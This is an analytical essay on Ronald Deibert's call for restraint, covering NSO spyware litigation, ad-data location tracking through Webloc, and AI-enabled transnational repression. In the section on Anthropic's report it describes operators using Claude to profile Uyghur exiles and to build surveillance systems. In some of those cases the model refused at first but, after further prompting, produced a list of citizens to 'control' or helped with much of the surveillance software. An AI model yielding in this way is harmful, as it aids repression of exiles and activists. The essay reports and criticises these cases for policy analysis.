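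The courts have enforced restraint more firmly, but on narrower grounds. According to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), WhatsApp won a ruling in late 2024, a jury awarded damages in 2025, and the court then granted a permanent injunction, which NSO has appealed. The injunction, issued in October 2025, bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. CyberScoop reported that NSO had warned such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". The judge also cut the damages from about $168 million to $4 million, reasoning that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". In December she refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025).

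That same winter someone used Pegasus on the iPhone of a Serbian student activist. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), published in September, dates the infection to between December 2025 and January 2026. The attack came through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, which an order protecting WhatsApp does not cover. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, has counted at least 14 people in Serbia, including an opposition member of parliament, whom Apple warned that spyware had targeted them. The student had received one of these warnings before the Lab examined the phone.

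Companies that Deibert wants to restrain have therefore become some of the most useful checks on the spyware trade. Meta won the injunction, and Apple alerted the victims. This is mixture in his sense, but it depends on the companies' interests. Apple, which had also sued NSO, dropped its case in 2024.

### What the reviewers object to

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who dislikes regulation, reviewed *Black Code* for the Technology Liberation Front. He agreed with the book's general direction but found the last chapter "highly aspirational" and short on case studies. A reviewer for E-International Relations asked what would make governments and companies comply, and how universities could act as custodians while budget cuts made them more dependent on private money.

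Deibert has partly answered the complaint about detail with the Coreflood case study and with proposals in *Reset* that are specific enough to draft as laws. Others have also tried to fill the gap. An essay from Stanford CIS (2016), a centre for internet law, proposed a shared duty to meet basic security standards, with institutions designed to discourage free riders, who benefit from others' precautions without taking their own. The question about compliance is harder to answer. The 2023 executive order was far more detailed than anything in *Black Code*, but it still left the decision to the agency that wanted the spyware.

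Thierer also argued that societies adapt. People have learned to live with spam and viruses, and informal networks of engineers and emergency response teams already keep order without much law. He thinks the interesting question is why the internet has not collapsed. He has a point about visible threats such as spam, which annoys millions of people, so providers have good reason to filter it. But a zero-click infection is invisible and strikes a few people whom a government dislikes, so most users never learn of it and cannot adapt to it. Adaptation still helps a little. The Lab believes that Apple fixed the flaw used against the Serbian student in iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025, so an up-to-date phone would probably have resisted that attack.

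The emergency response teams are also a weaker example than Thierer supposed. Most of the early teams were based in universities and research centres, and their members trusted one another across borders. This bottom-up approach to security worked, but it had no protection from the state. Deibert reports in his 2018 article that national security agencies have since brought many of the teams under their influence, making them less independent.

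Cristina D'Amico, writing for rabble.ca, objected from the left. She argued that liberalism is bad at explaining power, so Deibert cannot say why a corporation would accept limits. Organised labour has historically been one convincing answer, she said, but he hardly mentions it. Her first charge goes too far, since Deudney's republicanism is a theory of how power threatens people and how they can restrain it. But it explains why power needs checking better than it explains how people without power become able to check it. Workers have sometimes done so by protesting. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees protested, although the Pentagon found other suppliers. Such pressure is less likely at a spyware firm, where staff know from the start what they will be making. NSO has yielded mainly to courts and trade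 restrictions, which are the tools Deibert recommends.

Navneet Alang, in Quill and Quire, doubted that liberal and republican ideals were worth saving, because digital capitalism had co-opted them so thoroughly. Platforms do appeal to the liberal idea of choice, treating a click on "I agree" as sufficient consent. But republican thinkers hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if they agreed to it and the holder behaves well. On that view, limits on data collection are justified whether or not users consent, and this is the stricter kind of limit Deibert favours. He weakens the point when he calls the tradition simply "liberalism" in a passage that D'Amico quotes.

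Diamond, the friendliest of these critics, wanted a fuller plan for challenging the market dominance of the largest companies and asked how restraint could apply to autocracies. Data portability would make it easier to leave a dominant platform, and Alang notes that *Reset* also mentions breaking companies up, so the plan lacks only detail. The question about autocracies is more serious. Export controls can deny Western spyware to a government that has to buy it, but China builds its own surveillance technology and sells it abroad. Deibert suggests encryption, anti-censorship tools and a united front of democracies in the forums that set international rules. He has also argued since 2012 that democracies which weaken rights at home give autocracies an excuse. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean autocracies will copy democracies that behave well.

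### Who restrains the state

Deibert wants citizens to restrain governments and governments to restrain companies. D'Amico asked, "Who would restrain the restrainers?" Liberal-republicans reply that courts, legislatures, regulators, journalists and researchers should each be able to check the others, so that nobody goes unchecked. That works only if they can find out what the executive is doing, and recent American experience is discouraging.

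Rep. Summer Lee and her colleagues waited six months for an answer about ICE's spyware, and her office says the answer lacked the documents needed to verify any safeguards. Staff of the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC) had been asking for a briefing since December 2025, and a letter released by the committee shows that they had received nothing of substance by late July (HSGAC, 2026). The legislators involved all belong to the minority party, which generally cannot issue subpoenas, so congressional oversight has in practice depended on who won the last election.

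Congress can also question the vendor. Senator Ron Wyden's staff tried this with Paragon's American owner, which stopped replying. In November 2026 the White House made it harder for Congress to get answers from contractors of every kind. Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, reports that contractors must now tell the administration about requests from Congress and withhold whatever it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

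The most effective checks have come from outside the executive and Congress, through a private lawsuit, the press, and laboratories that examine phones. They are slow (WhatsApp waited six years for its injunction), and most act after the harm is done. But they don't need the cooperation of the agency they are checking, which is the best argument for Deibert's insistence on independent universities. He concedes that universities would need more public money and firmer guarantees of academic freedom to do this, and much of that support would have to come from the government he wants them to watch.

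Some of his proposals avoid part of the problem because they restrain companies without giving the state much new power. If the law stops a company from collecting location records, no agency can demand them or buy them from a data broker, as US agencies now can. By contrast, a law requiring platforms to remove certain posts would give officials a say over speech. Deibert tends to favour the first kind of rule, and his defence of Section 230 is consistent with that. Limiting what companies collect does not address spyware, however, because a government that can break into a phone does not need a company's records.

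## What the critique says about AI-enabled surveillance

Deibert's third painful truth is that social media encourage authoritarian practices, which include both the spread of falsehoods and states' use of commercial data. AI can aid the first by producing convincing fake videos and the second by sorting through records, but most of the Lab's recent work on AI concerns surveillance.

### From an advertisement to a police map

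Commercial data helps a state only after a company collects it, the state buys or seizes it, and someone works out what it reveals about a person. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes this process for location data from the advertising industry. The Israeli firm Cobwebs Technologies developed Webloc, a tracking system that the firm's American successor, Penlink, now sells to police forces and intelligence agencies.

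An auction lasting less than a second often decides which advertisement an app shows. To attract bids, the system sends information about the user to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms. It does this a few hundred times a day for the average European. Surveillance vendors can join the auctions or buy the data from brokers. Other brokers collect locations through tracking software that developers build into games, weather apps and dating apps. Each record carries an advertising ID, a number that identifies the phone.

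A 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police offered access to records from 500 million devices. With Webloc, an officer could draw a boundary on a map and list the phones inside it, or follow a single phone over time. One screenshot shows a person's route from Germany through Austria to Hungary. Webloc can do this without the owner's name, which is often easy to work out because a phone is usually at its owner's home at night and workplace during the day. Penlink told the Citizen Lab that Webloc now holds only location data, which its suppliers obtain with users' consent. The Lab could not verify this and does not know how many devices the system covers today.

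Webloc's customers include American police departments as well as Hungarian domestic intelligence. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Webloc and a companion product for sex-trafficking investigations, then used them to investigate cigarette thefts and to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited. Monitoring protests with a tool bought for another purpose is closer to what Deibert means by authoritarian than investigating thefts is. ICE bought licences worth up to $2.3 million for the year to September 2026, although an internal government report had found in 2023 that ICE and other agencies broke federal law in using purchased location data.

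Webloc supports Deibert's third claim in a way the Pegasus cases could not, because the advertising business supplied its data. It also suggests that limits on collection work, since Apple's tracking prompt, which cost Meta so much revenue, has made location data harder for the vendors to get. Citizen Lab's *A New Study Shows How Ad-Based Technology is Used for Surveillance* (2026) reports that when Deibert discussed the findings on American public radio, he explained that the internet has been designed around personal data surveillance.

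Deibert's written testimony to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026), describes governments that combine data from hacked phones, advertising brokers and platforms they have forced to hand over records. The resulting files can cover a person's home, job, usual routes, religion and friends.

### What AI adds

AI has had the least effect on the collection of advertising data, since the ad auctions ran for years without language models. It helps states build their own data-gathering tools, which once took teams of programmers. The largest change is in analysis. Reading a hundred thousand posts in several languages used to take a staff of linguists and analysts, so an agency had to choose whom to study. An agency can now use a language model to read them all, guess each writer's politics and location, and draft the report. Deibert expects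 AI to increase the "scale, speed, and precision" of repression. He also cites research showing that language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, which endangers activists who posted years ago believing that nobody could trace them.

According to an investigation by the journalist Szabolcs Panyi, which the Lab partly checked against documents, Hungary's security service acquired six Webloc licences in March 2026. In the same round it bought dozens of licences for Tangles, which profiles people from social media and other online sources, and several for "Full AI", a package that adds facial recognition, language processing and automated "insight generation" to Tangles. The documents do not show that anyone applied the AI package to Webloc's location data, and much of what Webloc does needs only a database and a map.

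The Citizen Lab's *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), by Kate Robertson, Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song, examined algorithmic policing in Canada, including software that Vancouver's police used to forecast where break-ins would happen. Such programs learn from police records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled. If officers watched one neighbourhood more closely, they recorded more crime there, and the program may send them back. The report called for a moratorium on systems that rely on large sets of historical police data until a judicial inquiry had reviewed them. Its concern about feedback and bias applies whether or not a company collected the data for profit.

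### The cases from Anthropic's report

In October 2026, Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen published *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. The article is about AI and digital transnational repression, which means a state's use of digital tools to monitor, threaten or silence people living outside its borders. Its cases all come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes surveillance operations that it disrupted between January and July.

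An operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude against Uyghurs in Syria. Other software had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude turned the messages into profiles that noted who was short of money, disillusioned or separated from family. The operator then picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese security services could threaten. Claude drafted opening messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. It refused several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. The operator also planned to have many accounts report exiled Uyghur journalists to the platforms, though Anthropic does not say that this happened.

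Other operations involved routine work. One system in China reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and scored them for political sensitivity. A commercial vendor gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The vendor had more than 255 fake accounts, but the project was still a pilot and Anthropic found no sign that the vendor had used them on real people. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to "control".

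The most alarming case is also domestic. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can produce a file on any phone number, and the operator had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes these files. A national interception system would once have needed many engineers, any of whom might have objected or told a journalist. When one person can build it with an AI model, the model's refusals have to provide some of that safeguard. They were a poor safeguard in Iran, where Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of the surveillance software.

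These are one company's accounts of its own product, and Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases, so they can't show how common such misuse is. They also don't show that the spying led to physical attacks. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. His description sounds more modest than Deibert's "tsunami", but lower costs can let governments monitor more people in the same groups. One Chinese religious affairs office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that used to take many teams. Its targets range from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

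The operators in these cases got their data mostly from public posts, chat groups, telephone networks and government registers, and very little of it from the advertising trade. Social media companies encouraged people to publish much of this material, but ending targeted advertising would not stop Mali's phone interception. The cases are strong evidence of authoritarian practices, but they only weakly support the critique of surveillance capitalism.

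The Lab's wording reflects the difference. *Uncovering Webloc* refers to the "personal data surveillance economy", a phrase Deibert has used as another name for surveillance capitalism. In his 2026 testimony, he speaks of "authoritarian practices" and credits Anthropic with a modest example of "self restraint" for refusing some American military uses of its models, but he never mentions surveillance capitalism. Pundyk and her co-authors base their requests to AI companies on the United Nations' guiding principles for business and human rights, so treating their article as an application of *Reset* is an interpretation.

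A summary by the anoni.net community, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), sets out those requests. Companies should treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat and report on it in a standard form, because nobody can tell what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI may have seen. They should also warn the communities under attack. Apple and Google already warn their own users about state-backed hacking, but a person profiled with Claude may never have used it, so warning users is not enough. Companies should preserve evidence and improve detection too. Searching for obviously repressive words misses some cases, so the researchers propose looking for combinations of activity, such as social media monitoring together with geolocation, profiling of weaknesses and inference of political views. The summary reports finding no public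 response from the companies by 8 November.

Even full compliance would not prevent all AI-enabled surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that some operators switched to open-source models, which they can run on their own computers, when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. Mali's platform already runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down.

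### Canada's argument about trust

Deibert has been blunter about AI policy than about the technology itself. In October 2025 he told the *Financial Post* that it was "astonishing" how the industry could experiment on human populations "largely unrestrained", and he wanted some form of control over the harms (quoted in Citizen Lab's *Canada isn’t doing its part to stop AI government surveillance*, 2025). The word "unrestrained" recalls restraint, the central principle of *Reset*, though he did not mention the book.

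That autumn Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national strategy. In an open letter, 160 civil society organisations and experts rejected this "national sprint". Deibert cites the letter in his testimony, including its complaint that the government had failed to deal properly with AI's harms. Critics organised a People's Consultation on AI instead. Deibert refused to take part in the official process because he did not want to "lend credibility" to it. He called for much more transparency from AI companies and for updated privacy laws, according to Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026).

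His colleagues have made related criticisms. Khoo, who worked on the 2020 policing report, wrote in The Walrus that institutions essential to democracy are being reoriented around "the false god of AI". *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) summarises a policy brief in which Citizen Lab researchers argue that Ottawa's "uncritical embrace of AI" and its closer ties with autocracies put diaspora communities at risk. Deibert objects in particular to Canada's agreement to work more closely with the United Arab Emirates, which he calls one of the world's worst human rights abusers.

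In its June 2026 strategy, the government says that Canada must trust AI to prosper. There is a reasonable case for this, since people and businesses that are afraid to use a helpful technology lose its benefits, and other countries will develop it anyway. Deibert accepts that AI may bring many economic and other benefits. But Webloc shows why trust is a poor substitute for rules. People trusted ordinary phone apps with their location, and the police got the data. A government that wants Canadians to trust AI would do better to pass the privacy laws first, which would also make it clearer to businesses what they may do.

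In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Jon Penney, a Lab research fellow, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that the most serious long-term effect of AI surveillance will be on what people dare to say and do, even if they never become targets. They quote Larry Ellison of Oracle predicting that citizens will behave well because "we’re constantly recording and reporting". The version on Schneier's blog, *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), ends with proposals to ban facial recognition, limit the tracking and retention of data, regulate the most invasive uses of AI and break up powerful alliances between states and technology companies. Penney has also testified that AI makes human rights abuses easier and activism harder.

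There is some evidence for such chilling effects. Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency. In the Lab's interviews with targets of transnational repression, many described withdrawing from other exiles and from public life. But the Wikipedia study measured reading habits long before today's AI, and the interviewees already knew that a government was targeting them, so neither source can show how much more cautious a whole population becomes under AI surveillance.

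### Watching users to catch abusers

Anthropic could describe the operation against Uyghurs in detail because it could examine what the operator had typed. AI companies would have to monitor their users to detect repression, and preserving the evidence would mean keeping conversations that a privacy law might require them to delete. In his testimony, Deibert calls the companies' disclosures of misuse "laudable", then asks whether they are secretly handing users' data to governments.

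Canada confronted this conflict after a mass shooting in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the conversations did not reveal a credible and imminent plan, its standard for a report. Ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said it would refer more such cases to the police.

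The victims' families would understandably want a lower threshold, but it also sends the police more conversations from people who were writing fiction, venting anger or looking for help. Suppose that ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches all ten but wrongly flags one user in a thousand would give the police about 10,000 names. People who know this may stop confiding in chatbots, which is the kind of chilling effect Penney describes.

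The Lab's researchers are asking for something narrower. Bulk profiling of exiles is easier to recognize than one person's violent thoughts, and warning a community does not report a user to the police. Even so, companies that flag the pattern the researchers describe could also flag their allies. A human rights group that studies a militia's social media accounts, works out where its members are and records their politics would look rather like a security bureau. Someone at the company would have to read the conversations to tell the two apart.

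Deibert's principle of restraint suggests how to limit this power without abolishing it. A law could define what companies may search for, how long they may keep the results and when they must report a user to the police. Outside auditors could check how often the companies are wrong. Deibert has called for independent audits of all technology platforms, but he has not said what the threshold for reporting a user should be. After Tumbler Ridge, a company had to choose that threshold itself, under pressure from ministers.

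### Who pays for the chatbot

An AI company that sells subscriptions does not need to predict or influence its customers' behaviour for advertisers, so surveillance capitalism describes it poorly. When customers pay a flat monthly fee, heavier use costs the company more, so it has less reason than Facebook to make its product compulsive. Business customers often insist that the company not train its models on their data. Such companies still collect a great deal of data, and many train on consumers' conversations unless the customer opts out, but using conversations to improve a model is different from selling predictions about the customer.

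Advertising changes that. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to choose the posts and advertisements they see. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American users on its free and cheapest plans. It said that advertisers would not see conversations or affect the answers, and that users could turn personalisation off. These promises rule out anything like the auctions behind Webloc, which send data to hundreds of firms. But OpenAI still has a reason to learn more about each user and to keep people talking. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and politics in more detail than they would post on Facebook. *Reset* describes this business well, though Deibert wrote it before ChatGPT existed.

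Paying for a chatbot removes much of the company's commercial motive to profile users, but a government can still get access to their records. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until that September and covered both paying subscribers and free ChatGPT users.
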